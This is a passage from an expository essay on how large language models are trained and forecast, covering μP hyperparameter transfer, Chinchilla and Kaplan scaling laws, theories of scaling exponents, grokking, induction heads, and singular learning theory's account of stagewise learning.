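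That result shows that a fitted rule can beat a derived one at a realistic scale, but it less clearly refutes μP's rule for width. Zhou and colleagues combined that rule with others for depth, experts, weight decay and length of training, and in both comparisons they also had to extrapolate from about 200 billion tokens to 500 billion. Any of these additions could explain why the derived rule did worse. They also found that giving the embeddings their own learning rate made no significant difference, which is hard to reconcile with Kalra and Barkeshli's result, though the two groups used different models and tests.

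Trial and error on this scale also takes a lot of computation. If Zhou and colleagues tried all seven of their candidate rates at all four sizes, the fitting runs took roughly as much computation as training the 12-billion-parameter model. Their search for μP settings, on a proxy with 2 billion parameters, also took considerable computation. A laboratory that trains many similar models can spread the computation across them by reusing the formula, but a change of architecture or data might require a new fit.

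So engineers could probably have found the exponents by experiment, and the short calculation for a single neuron shows that they could have found some of them without heavy mathematics. But even a short calculation is a theory if it gives the right exponent before the experiment. The published reports don't show how common the practice is at the companies with the most capable models, because those companies disclose little about how they choose their settings.

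### What the rules leave out

The inputs to μP are the shape of the network and the choice of optimiser. The rules don't depend on the training data, so developers would divide the hidden learning rate by the same factor of 16 whether they were training a model to answer honestly or to deceive. The rules predict which settings will bring the larger model's loss close to its lowest value, but not what that loss will be.

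Yang and colleagues describe the best learning rate as a coarse property that settles at small widths, and the function the network computes as a fine detail that settles much more slowly as width increases. This difference makes transfer useful, but it also limits what a proxy can reveal. A proxy of width 256 can give nearly the right learning rate for a model of width 4,096 while still answering particular questions quite differently. Safety researchers mostly need to know how the larger model will answer.

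## What do scaling laws predict, and what explains them?

μP doesn't forecast a larger model's loss, so developers use scaling laws for that. Scaling laws also help them decide how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a bigger model and more text.

### A forecast from five constants

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They then fitted the final losses with

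L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that a perfect predictor would have, which isn't zero because nobody can fully predict text. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

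Two models from DeepMind, Gopher and Chinchilla, took nearly the same amount of computation to train. The formula gives these losses for them:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

A model that always had to guess among about seven equally likely tokens would have a loss of 1.94. According to the formula, Gopher was too large for the amount of text it was trained on, and a model a quarter of the size would reach a lower loss with four or five times as much text.

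Hoffmann and colleagues predicted the best split of Gopher's computation before training Chinchilla to test it. Chinchilla beat Gopher and several other larger models on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than seven percentage points above Gopher.

Each further reduction in loss takes more computation. Pehlevan's *Scaling neural networks* gives a rule of thumb that ten times the computation cuts the loss by about 10%. For the same increase starting from Chinchilla, the formula predicts a cut of only about 4%, from 1.94 to 1.86, because most of the remaining loss is the floor E.

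### One dataset, several sets of constants

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to repeat the fit. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published figure. Their constants were noticeably different: E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37.

The difference had two causes. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Their fitting program had also stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, as one of the lead authors later confirmed. The early stop also made the error bars far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that error bars that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs.

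The revision barely changes the predicted loss for Chinchilla itself, which is 1.94 with the old constants and 1.97 with the new ones. But the new constants leave less room for improvement. They put the floor 0.16 below Chinchilla's loss, while the old ones put it 0.25 below. For a model with 100 times Chinchilla's parameters and 100 times its data, the old constants predict a loss of 1.75 and the new ones predict 1.85.

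At Chinchilla's compute budget, the original fit implies about 70 training tokens per parameter and the revised fit about 20. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla at roughly 20, the ratio implied by their two other methods. They had noticed that the fitted formula gave smaller optimal models than those methods did, and attributed this to slight curvature in the data and the way the fit weighted the runs. Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the original fit's optimization stopping early.

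Researchers are still finding problems of this kind. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in another of the three methods. It also shows that fitting the loss gives different constants from fitting its logarithm, even on the same runs. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the standard procedure for fitting the formula, which starts a search from each of 4,500 combinations of constants and keeps the best result.

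The formula itself may also need changing. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different way of combining model size and data. When both formulas were fitted to a large grid of runs, they had similar errors on the most distant extrapolations, 2.5 for Chinchilla's and 2.3 for the new one. When they were fitted to a more restricted set of runs, Chinchilla's error was 9.8 and the new formula's was 1.6.

### How Kaplan's fit went wrong

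Chinchilla corrected a scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020. Their fit implied that a developer with ten times more computation should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more data. In the Chinchilla paper, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. With 10,000 times more computation, the model would be about 900 times larger and the dataset 10 times larger under Kaplan's law, whereas each would be 100 times larger under Chinchilla's.

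Kaplan's law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on one or two tokens per parameter, far below Chinchilla's 20. By Chinchilla's formula, developers used a lot of computation to train models that were too big for their data.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually over a run, and Kaplan's schedule was far too long for the shorter runs. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this and other suspects with more than 900 training runs. They first reproduced Kaplan's result, then corrected one thing at a time. The exponent a in the table describes how the best model size grows with computation C, as Cᵃ:

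| Setup | Exponent a | Growth in best size for 10× computation |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's settings | 0.84 | 6.8× |
| Count the last layer's computation | 0.71 | 5.1× |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 4.0× |
| Fit the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 | 3.7× |
| Tune the optimiser for each size (constant rate) | 0.50 | 3.1× |

(Kaplan and colleagues' own figure was 0.88 before they adjusted it for batch size and 0.73 afterwards, which is where the advice to grow 5.5-fold comes from.)

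The important mistakes all affected small models most. Leaving out the last layer undercounted computation by about 10% in the largest models but about 90% in the smallest. The warmup, during which the learning rate climbs to its full value, lasted 1.57 billion tokens, longer than the ideal training run for some small models. Every model also used the same large batch, so the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps. The learning-rate schedule, which Hoffmann and colleagues suspected, made little difference, and Porian and colleagues got Chinchilla's exponent without lowering the learning rate at all.

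Errors that shrink with model size tilt the fitted line, and extrapolation magnifies the tilt. After a thousandfold increase in computation, exponents of 0.84 and 0.50 give model sizes that differ by a factor of ten. The usual check on a fit did not reveal this problem. In the reproduction of Kaplan's law, the straight line explained 99.9% of the variation in the data, but the data came from small models that were badly tuned. A theory that derived the exponent might have exposed the problem, but there was none, so correcting the advice on model size took two years and several hundred more training runs, and finding out why it had been wrong took another two years.

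*Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that the corrected ratio, 20 tokens per parameter, gives the lowest loss for a fixed *training* budget. That budget excludes the computation needed to run the model, so a developer who expects heavy use may prefer a smaller model trained for much longer, which takes less computation per use. Olmo 3 was trained on about 170 tokens per parameter, well past Chinchilla's ratio.

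### From loss to abilities

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known forecast of a large model's loss. OpenAI fitted the curve L = aC^b + c, where L is loss and C is training compute, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run, and the final loss was very close to the curve. So a fitted law can predict loss across a factor of 10,000 in compute without a theory to explain it, at least when the developer uses the same training method at every size.

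OpenAI also tried to forecast GPT-4's programming ability by extrapolating the pass rate on part of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The forecast was mostly accurate, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group of problems. On another task, Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge if a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed this trend.

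Part of the difficulty is in how tests turn probabilities into scores. Suppose two models both give the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.3. One spreads the rest evenly over three wrong answers, at about 0.23 each, and gets the question right. The other puts 0.4 on a single wrong answer and gets it wrong. The loss on the right answer is identical. To forecast the score, a developer has to forecast how much probability goes to particular wrong answers, and that changes with scale much less regularly. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) identified this mechanism in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*. (Some abilities also seem to appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly.)

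Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) pooled existing data on forecasts of downstream task performance in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. Performance scaled predictably in only 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the trend. Forecasts of loss have a much better record, but developers and regulators usually want to know about abilities.

Reinforcement learning needs a different curve, because its usual measure is a success rate, which can't rise above 100%. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used an S-shaped one:

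R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B).

R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, M is the amount of computation at which the model is halfway from R₀ to A, and B measures how steeply the success rate climbs. Some choices of training method changed the ceiling, while many others mostly changed how fast the model approached it. In the longest run, on a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 processor-hours correctly predicted the success rate over the next 50,000.

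That is a twofold extrapolation, whereas GPT-4's loss was extrapolated by a factor of at least 10,000. The shape of the curve makes it hard to forecast from much earlier points. Suppose two runs both start at a success rate of 20%, with B = 1. One has a ceiling of 60% and gets halfway from its start to its ceiling at C = 1,000. The other has a ceiling of 100% and gets halfway at C = 2,000. At C = 100 their success rates are 23.6% and 23.8%, a difference that random noise could easily hide. At C = 9,000 they are 56% and 85%. A developer with only the early part of the curve could not reliably tell which run it was.

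### Where the exponents might come from

The value of a scaling exponent depends on the formula fitted to the loss. Kaplan's formula has no floor, and its exponents for model size and data are both below 0.1. Chinchilla's formula subtracts a floor from the loss, and the remainder falls faster, with exponents around 0.3. A theory therefore has to specify whether it explains the total loss or the part above the floor. Simon and colleagues list several possible explanations, each of which depends on a different assumption about the data or the model.

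**The dimension of the data.** Suppose the inputs lie close to a smooth surface with d dimensions, and a larger model divides that surface into smaller patches. Halving the width of the patches takes 4 times as many patches in two dimensions, but about a million times as many in twenty. With N patches, the width shrinks as N^(−1/d), so if the error is proportional to the kth power of the width, it falls as N^(−k/d). Small exponents then mean high-dimensional data. This explanation assumes that the data has a definite dimension and that the right answer varies smoothly with the input. Both assumptions are plausible for images of a rotating object, but harder to interpret for text, where changing one word can reverse the meaning.

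**Power laws in the task.** Suppose instead that language consists of many separate skills or facts, that the k-th most common comes up with a frequency proportional to k^(−1.3), and that models learn the common ones first. A model that has learned the n most common still makes errors on the rest, whose total frequency falls as n^(−0.3). This explanation assumes a power law in the frequencies to derive one in the errors. The assumption is reasonable because word frequencies follow a power law, but power-law scaling may not require it. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Barkeshli and colleagues, who found power-law scaling on artificial data with no explicit power law in it, such as random walks on graphs.

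A language model has to represent tens of thousands of tokens with vectors of only a few thousand dimensions, so the vectors overlap, which is called **superposition**. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* describes a theory of this by Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore. They find that if a model represents just the most common features, its loss follows a power law only when the feature frequencies do. If it represents all the features and lets them overlap, the loss comes from interference between them and shrinks as 1/m, where m is the model's width, almost regardless of the frequencies.

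"Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling" examined the output layers of four families of open models, with up to about 70 billion parameters. All the tokens were represented, and the squared overlaps between their vectors shrank as 1/m, where m is the model's width. The loss fell with width with an exponent of 0.91, and Chinchilla's data gave 0.88, against a predicted 1. An exponent near 1 for width is compatible with Chinchilla's 0.34 for parameters, because if depth grows in proportion to width, the number of parameters N grows roughly as m³, and 1/m is then roughly proportional to N^(−1/3).

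The theory explains existing loss measurements, but the overlaps provide a separate check on the mechanism, and few rival explanations have one. The theory also makes the risky prediction that the gains from width will end once the width reaches the size of the vocabulary, because every token can then have its own direction. But the theory deals with width, so it doesn't by itself explain the exponent for data.

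These explanations aren't mutually exclusive, and different limits could dominate in different models. It is hard to choose among them from loss curves because all three can produce a straight line on the same kind of graph. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, doubts that theoretical derivations can fully explain the variety of exponents researchers have measured.

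### Kepler before Newton

Atanasov, a physicist at Harvard, compares the field to astronomy before Newton. Neuroscience News' *Why Massive AI Models Actually Generalize Better* quotes him saying that Newton's laws of gravity were discovered "first by identifying scaling laws between the orbital periods of planets and their radii". Kepler found that the length of a planet's year is proportional to its distance from the sun to the power 3/2. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the sun as Earth is, so the law correctly predicts that its year lasts 5.2^1.5, or about 11.9, Earth years. Kepler couldn't explain the 3/2, but Newton later derived it from a force that weakens with the square of the distance.

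Scaling laws resemble Kepler's laws in that the empirical pattern was found before a theory to explain it. But the exponent in Kepler's third law is the same for every planet, while the exponents of scaling laws vary with the data and sometimes with the fitting method. A theory of scaling would have to explain that variation as well as the power law.

The model that prompted the comparison, from Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, describes ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of features to data while penalising large weights. With a limited number of examples, chance distorts the measured correlations between the features. Atanasov and colleagues show that, on average, this distortion has the same effect as fitting the true correlations with a larger penalty, so it limits overfitting. They call the larger value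 a renormalised penalty, after a technique in physics that absorbs small-scale fluctuations into a few constants. The constant κ in the kernel formula for test error serves as this penalty.

In this model, when data are scarce relative to model size, the error falls as a power of the amount of data, D. The exponent depends on how quickly the features' strengths and their importance to the task fall off. When data are plentiful and model size is the limit, the error approaches a plateau set by model size, and the gap shrinks as 1/D whatever those rates are. Randomness in the features can also limit improvement well before the examples outnumber the parameters.

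*ChatGPT, Claude und Co*, in the German magazine Spektrum, declared the riddle of language models solved in its headline, but its text called the result a possible explanation. The more cautious wording is right, because the model's unusual exponents come from power laws that the theorists assume in the data and the task. The model's features are also fixed, as in lazy training, and Cagnetta and colleagues argue that theories of this kind offer limited guidance about language models. According to Europa Press, Pehlevan suggests only that the same mechanism might explain why large networks avoid overfitting.

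### Calculating an exponent from text

Cagnetta and colleagues claim the first theory that predicts a scaling exponent for modern language models from measurable properties of ordinary text. It covers the case where data are scarce and where model size and computation are not. The argument has four steps:

1. Words influence each other less the further apart they are. The correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^(−β). (This β is unrelated to Chinchilla's.)
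2. A sample of P tokens has random noise of about 1/√P in its measured correlations. A model can learn to use a token n places back only if the correlation stands out from the noise, so its useful context reaches back about P^(1/(2β)) tokens.
3. Longer context makes the next token easier to predict. The loss that remains when a model makes perfect use of n tokens falls towards its floor as n^(−γ).
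4. Putting these together, the loss above the floor falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

They measured the two statistics in TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, and in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

| Text | β | γ | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.88 | 0.325 | 0.185 |
| WikiText | 0.94 | 0.265 | 0.141 |

For TinyStories, ten times as much text should let a model use context 3.7 times as long and cut the loss above the floor by 35%. Cagnetta and colleagues then trained transformers on samples of different sizes, and the measured slopes were consistent with the predictions. The match on WikiText is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the predicted slope is uncertain by ±0.025.

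Cagnetta and colleagues also ran a stricter test, using the loss at each context length separately. These curves look quite different because a model needs more training text to benefit from a longer context. When the researchers rescaled them using only β and γ, they fell onto nearly a single curve. This supports the mechanism as well as the final number.

Predicting the exponent still requires training models first. The correlations come from counting tokens, but there are too many possible contexts to get γ that way, so the researchers estimated it from the losses of models they had already trained on the largest samples. The agreement still wasn't automatic, because γ describes how loss changes with the length of context, while the predicted exponent describes how it changes with the amount of training text. Several architectures gave similar values of γ, including one that works by counting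 matching passages, which suggests that γ is a property of the text.

The theory also assumes that a model quickly learns to use the context within its reach. The experiments support this for transformers, but Cagnetta and colleagues expect it to fail for kernels and shallow networks. They say another architecture might learn with a better exponent, as convolutional networks do on certain artificial languages. Dębowski derives a scaling law from a similar assumption about context without assuming that correlations fall as a power law, so even a match between theory and experiment leaves some doubt about which assumptions are essential.

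With the largest samples in the experiments, models could use only a few tens of tokens of context, or a few sentences. Current models train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at once, and nobody knows whether the two power laws continue that far. In WikiText the correlations change slope after about 32 tokens, and Cagnetta and colleagues used only the part before the change. The formula gives the slope of the loss curve but not its height, so a developer would need at least one measured run to predict a loss. Developers budget computation, and Dębowski writes that a derivation for it still seems to be missing, although Atanasov and colleagues cite one that two of them produced with Bordelon for a linear model.

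## Do abilities form in stages that can be foreseen?

Scaling laws forecast a model's average loss over a huge number of tokens, so a new ability may hardly affect it. Researchers can look for new abilities by saving copies of the model throughout training and studying what has formed inside each one. They have found that some abilities form in recognisable stages, and have worked out two examples in unusual detail.

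### Addition on a circle

Small networks sometimes fit all their training examples, keep failing on new ones for thousands of steps, and then abruptly start getting them right. Researchers call this grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a network that had grokked.

A one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37. The model trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, using every training pair at every step. It soon got all the training pairs right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until roughly step 10,000, then rose to nearly 100%.

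The finished network turns each number into an angle on a circle, much as a clock face does with hours, and adds the angles. Going past a full turn has the same effect as subtracting 113. The network does this at five frequencies at once. Its score for a possible answer c to the sum a + b is roughly a weighted total of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Each cosine equals 1 at the right answer, so with equal weights the five would add up to 5 there and to about −2 for an answer that is off by one. The loss rose significantly when Nanda and colleagues deleted any one of the five frequencies from the output, and it fell by 70% when they deleted everything except those five.

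They then went back through the saved copies and measured how much each one relied on these five frequencies:

| Steps | Phase | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Memorisation | Training loss fell, without any help from the five frequencies |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Circuit formation | The network came to rely on the five frequencies, while training and test loss stayed flat |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Clean-up | The memorised answers faded, and test loss suddenly dropped |

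Weight decay probably drives the change. The circle method needs smaller weights than memorising does, so weight decay gradually favours it. With less weight decay, the networks took much longer to generalise, and without it or some similar form of regularisation they didn't grok at all. With enough training pairs, the delay disappeared.

So the network had been changing steadily for about 8,000 steps before the change showed in its test score. The measurements that reveal this change are hard to use as a warning, because they depend on knowing the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues got from the finished network. They also write that they have no general way to predict when the jump will come. Their explanation is very thorough, but it came after the event, covers a single task, and took a lot of manual analysis.

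*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) aims to explain the whole training timeline of a two-layer network without attention. It attributes the choice of frequencies to a lottery-ticket mechanism, in which some parts of a network come to dominate because their random starting weights happened to suit the task. If that is right, researchers could perhaps predict from the starting weights which frequencies will win, and then follow the circuit as it forms.

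### Copying a pattern

Language models also go through an abrupt change early in training, when induction heads form. Attention heads are the separate units within a layer that each perform attention, and an induction head is one that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If a passage has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and reaches "Mrs" again, the head finds the earlier "Mrs" and raises the probability of the token that followed it. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that attaches to each token a record of the one before. An ordinary transformer therefore needs at least two layers to form this two-head circuit.

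Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. To gauge how well each model used the preceding text, they measured how much better it predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, the loss on the 500th token was less than 0.15 lower than on the 50th. By about 5 billion tokens, it was roughly 0.4 lower, which means the model gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability. The difference then stayed the same for the rest of training, in models of many sizes.

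Induction heads formed in the same window. The training loss curve also had a small bump there, the only stretch where the loss began to fall faster instead of slowing down. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing the name "Dursleys" when it had already appeared in the text. They became worse at predicting the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because they now predicted "Dursley" again.

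The timing alone could be a coincidence, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to let each head also use the token before the one it was attending to. If induction heads cause the improvement, it should now appear in one-layer models too, and it might appear earlier in deeper models. Both predictions about the transition came from understanding the circuit, and both were correct. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads also removed almost all of the improvement.

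The evidence for large models is only correlational. Olsson and colleagues worked with as few as 15 saved copies, and they note that another change, such as learning to combine heads across layers, could have caused both the induction heads and the improvement. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports the same pattern in a controlled setting, where the loss suddenly fell almost to zero as the circuit formed. After that, cutting the direct link from the first-layer heads to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, although those heads had helped earlier in training.

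From these results, one could guess that the next transformer of this kind would change between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. That guess would extrapolate from past runs, as a scaling law does. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) come closer to deriving the timing. They studied a minimal task and a modified transformer, and proved that training never leaves a 19-dimensional subspace of the weights. In their experiments, only three of those dimensions mattered for the induction head. Within these three, the time until the head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context roughly quadruples the time. Few results give a formula for when an ability will appear, and this one applies to a much simpler model than any in use.

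### Weights that make no difference

Both of these explanations are about a particular circuit. Singular learning theory (SLT), which Sumio Watanabe developed, offers a general reason why learning might happen in stages.

Singular learning theory (SLT) starts from the fact that many weight settings can give the same function. In the two-weight network w₂w₁x, for example, only the product w₂w₁ matters. Counting parameters therefore overstates how complicated the network is. SLT replaces the count with the learning coefficient, λ, which depends on the volume of weight settings near a solution that have almost the same loss.

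Take a solution with the lowest loss in its neighbourhood, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of that minimum. As ε shrinks towards zero, this volume shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ,

sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor. For a single weight with loss w², the settings within ε run from −√ε to √ε, so the volume is 2ε^(1/2) and λ = 1/2. With loss w⁴, it is 2ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first volume 100-fold but the second only tenfold. A lower coefficient means that more of the nearby settings are nearly as good.

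In a model where every weight matters separately, λ is half the number of weights. In the two-weight network, λ is 1/2 instead of 1 when the right product is 1, because the good settings form a narrow strip along the curve w₂w₁ = 1 and only the strip's width shrinks with ε.

Sharpness doesn't capture all of these distinctions. The loss w⁴ has zero curvature at its minimum, and so does a loss that doesn't depend on w, but their learning coefficients are 1/4 and 0.

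### When the simpler solution loses

SLT's main results are about Bayesian learning. Gradient descent moves one setting of the weights along a path, whereas Bayesian learning gives every possible setting a probability and updates these probabilities as data arrive. After n examples, a setting's probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(−nL), where L is its average loss on those examples.

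To compare two solutions, add up the probability in the neighbourhood of each. The settings that still count are those whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum, because the rest have become much less probable. Their volume is about n^(−λ), so the neighbourhood's total probability is about exp(−nL)·n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy,

F = n·L + λ·log n,

plus smaller terms. The neighbourhood with the lowest free energy holds most of the probability.

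Suppose solution B has a loss 0.01 lower than solution A, but a coefficient 5 higher. B's advantage in the first term is 0.01n, and its disadvantage in the second is 5 log n:

| Examples n | B's advantage from loss | B's disadvantage from complexity | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 34.5 | A |
| 3,000 | 30 | 40.0 | A |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | neither |
| 5,000 | 50 | 42.6 | B |
| 10,000 | 100 | 46.1 | B |

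The switch is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy. At 3,000 examples, A is more than 20,000 times as probable as B, and at 5,000 examples, B is more than 1,600 times as probable as A. With more solutions available, the theory gives a series of such switches, each usually to a solution with lower loss and a higher coefficient.

The smaller terms still affect the timing. If B's neighbourhood had started with a thousandth of A's probability, the switch would have come at about 4,940 examples instead of 4,170. Forecasting a stage this way would require knowing both solutions in advance, along with their losses, their coefficients and preferably their starting probabilities.

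### Measuring the coefficient

Nobody can calculate these volumes directly for a network with millions of weights. Researchers instead use an estimator by Lau and colleagues. Starting from the trained weights w*, it takes many small gradient steps with random noise added, and a penalty keeps the weights from straying too far. The estimate is

λ ≈ nβ × (average loss along the way − loss at w*),

where nβ sets how strongly the loss holds the weights in place. If many nearby settings are nearly as good, the noise does little damage and the estimate is low. The formula gives the right answer in the two simple cases. For w², ignoring the penalty, the average rise in loss is 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is 1/2. For w⁴, the average rise is 1/(4nβ), which gives 1/4.

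The local learning coefficient is defined only at a minimum of the loss, but researchers estimate it throughout training, when the weights are probably not at a minimum. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, add that nobody knows a transformer's true coefficient, so the estimates can't be checked against it. They trust the ranking of the estimates more than their values.

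The noise also needs careful tuning. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, describe three ways it can go wrong: the noisy steps can train the model further, drift to weights that perform no better than a generic policy, or stay so close to the start that random error dominates the result.

### Stages in small transformers

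Developmental interpretability is the study of a model's internal structure by looking at how that structure forms during training. Timaeus, a research group that has since joined Resolution, has used the learning coefficient in much of its work in this area.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the coefficient in two small transformers. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters and two attention layers. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned to fit a straight-line relationship from examples in its input. They marked a stage boundary wherever the coefficient levelled off, and only then looked for changes in what the models did.

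Most of the stages corresponded to something recognisable. The language model first learned which tokens tend to follow which, then common longer phrases. It then formed attention heads that attend to the previous token, followed by induction heads. The second model first learned to give the best answer possible without using its input examples, then learned to use them, and finally specialised in the kinds of problem it had trained on. Runs with different random starting weights went through similar stages. Measures of curvature didn't show clear boundaries between the second model's stages.

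Hoogland and colleagues identified the stages after they had occurred. They set the boundaries from the coefficient alone, which gave some protection against hindsight. This protection was only partial for the language model. They chose its architecture because earlier work had shown that induction heads form in it, so they already knew they were likely to find them.

The coefficient also fell during some stages. The free energy allows for this, because a lower coefficient is always preferable at the same loss. But a framework that allows both rises and falls is harder to refute, unless someone works out in advance which to expect.

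Wang and colleagues estimated a separate coefficient for each attention head in a language model of the same kind, letting only that head's weights vary. The heads' coefficients followed similar curves early in training, then separated into groups. Clustering algorithms given only these curves grouped the heads by what they did. In the second layer, heads with higher coefficients had memorised a larger number of common phrases, while heads with lower coefficients followed simple rules such as copying patterns or matching brackets.

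They also predicted how the coefficients would change when estimated on code instead of general text. Because code is repetitive, they expected the induction heads' coefficients to rise. They expected the coefficients of heads that had memorised phrases rare in code to fall. Both predictions were correct. One of the two induction heads also had a clearly higher coefficient on code than the other, which suggested that it specialised in patterns common in code. When they removed each head in turn, the examples on which performance dropped most without the higher-coefficient head did tend to involve punctuation and special characters. These predictions were about the internal structure of a model they had already trained, though, not about what would form next.

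In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of noisy sampling to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. For each of 780,000 tokens, taken with the text before it, they measured how each attention head's behaviour varied with the loss on that token. This measure, called the susceptibility, estimates how the head would respond if the token became slightly more common in the training data. In theory, tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should produce similar responses, and so form clusters.

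Gordon and colleagues found 510 clusters, and most of a random sample had a single clear theme. For example, asterisks for multiplication and asterisks for italics fell into different clusters, while "will", "must", "should" and "would" shared one. About half of the clusters matched features found in a somewhat larger model by sparse autoencoders, a separate method of breaking a network's activity into interpretable parts. Clusters from the small model also held together in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but searching the larger models directly found fewer clusters, between 241 and 358.

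The theory gave a reason to expect clusters, without specifying which ones. The result is a map of a trained model, not a forecast, and nobody has yet shown that the method works on models of the largest size. (Researchers hope to run the calculation in reverse, to choose training data that produces a wanted structure.)

### Stages in reinforcement learning

The best example of SLT predicting something about stages is in the reinforcement learning paper by Elliott and colleagues. They replaced loss with regret, the gap between the reward a policy earns and the most it could earn, and proved a version of the free energy formula in which n counts attempts at the task.

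From this they predicted that, in ordinary training, regret would fall in sudden drops with plateaus between them, and the learning coefficient would rise at each drop. Other researchers had already observed plateaus and drops in reinforcement learning, so the rise in the coefficient was the more informative prediction.

They tested it on a simulated mouse looking for cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. In the main set of runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of training episodes and at a random position in the rest. Training went through three main stages, and the estimates below are averages over 25 separately trained networks:

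| Stage | What the mouse does | Average coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 |

The coefficient rose quickly at each transition, as predicted. Within the third stage it gradually fell again, while the mouse's behaviour hardly changed.

The theory didn't forecast when the transitions would happen. Elliott and colleagues instead fitted a formula to the completed runs, which used the share of episodes with random cheese, α, and how far ahead the reward makes it worth planning, h. The number of training steps before the change from stage 1 to stage 2 was about

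−180 + 688α + 15h.

This was accurate to within about 9%, but that accuracy was measured on the same runs used for the fit. In two of the twelve combinations of settings tested, the networks skipped stage 2.

Researchers could in principle use the free energy to predict the timing, since the critical n depends on differences in regret and in the coefficient, and they can measure both. But while the proof covers the best policies under certain conditions, it needs a further assumption for intermediate ones like stages 1 and 2, and that assumption has to be checked case by case. Nobody knows how many examples of Bayesian learning one step of gradient descent corresponds to, either.

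### Gradient descent isn't Bayesian

That second gap is the most common criticism of SLT. Its theorems describe a process that compares all weight settings at once, and nobody trains a large model that way.

In the grokking experiment, the network that learned addition trained on the same roughly 3,800 pairs at every step, so the amount of data, n, never changed. A Bayesian learner with a fixed n has one preferred set of solutions and never switches to another. Applying the free energy formula to grokking therefore requires treating training time as a substitute for the amount of data, and no theorem justifies that.

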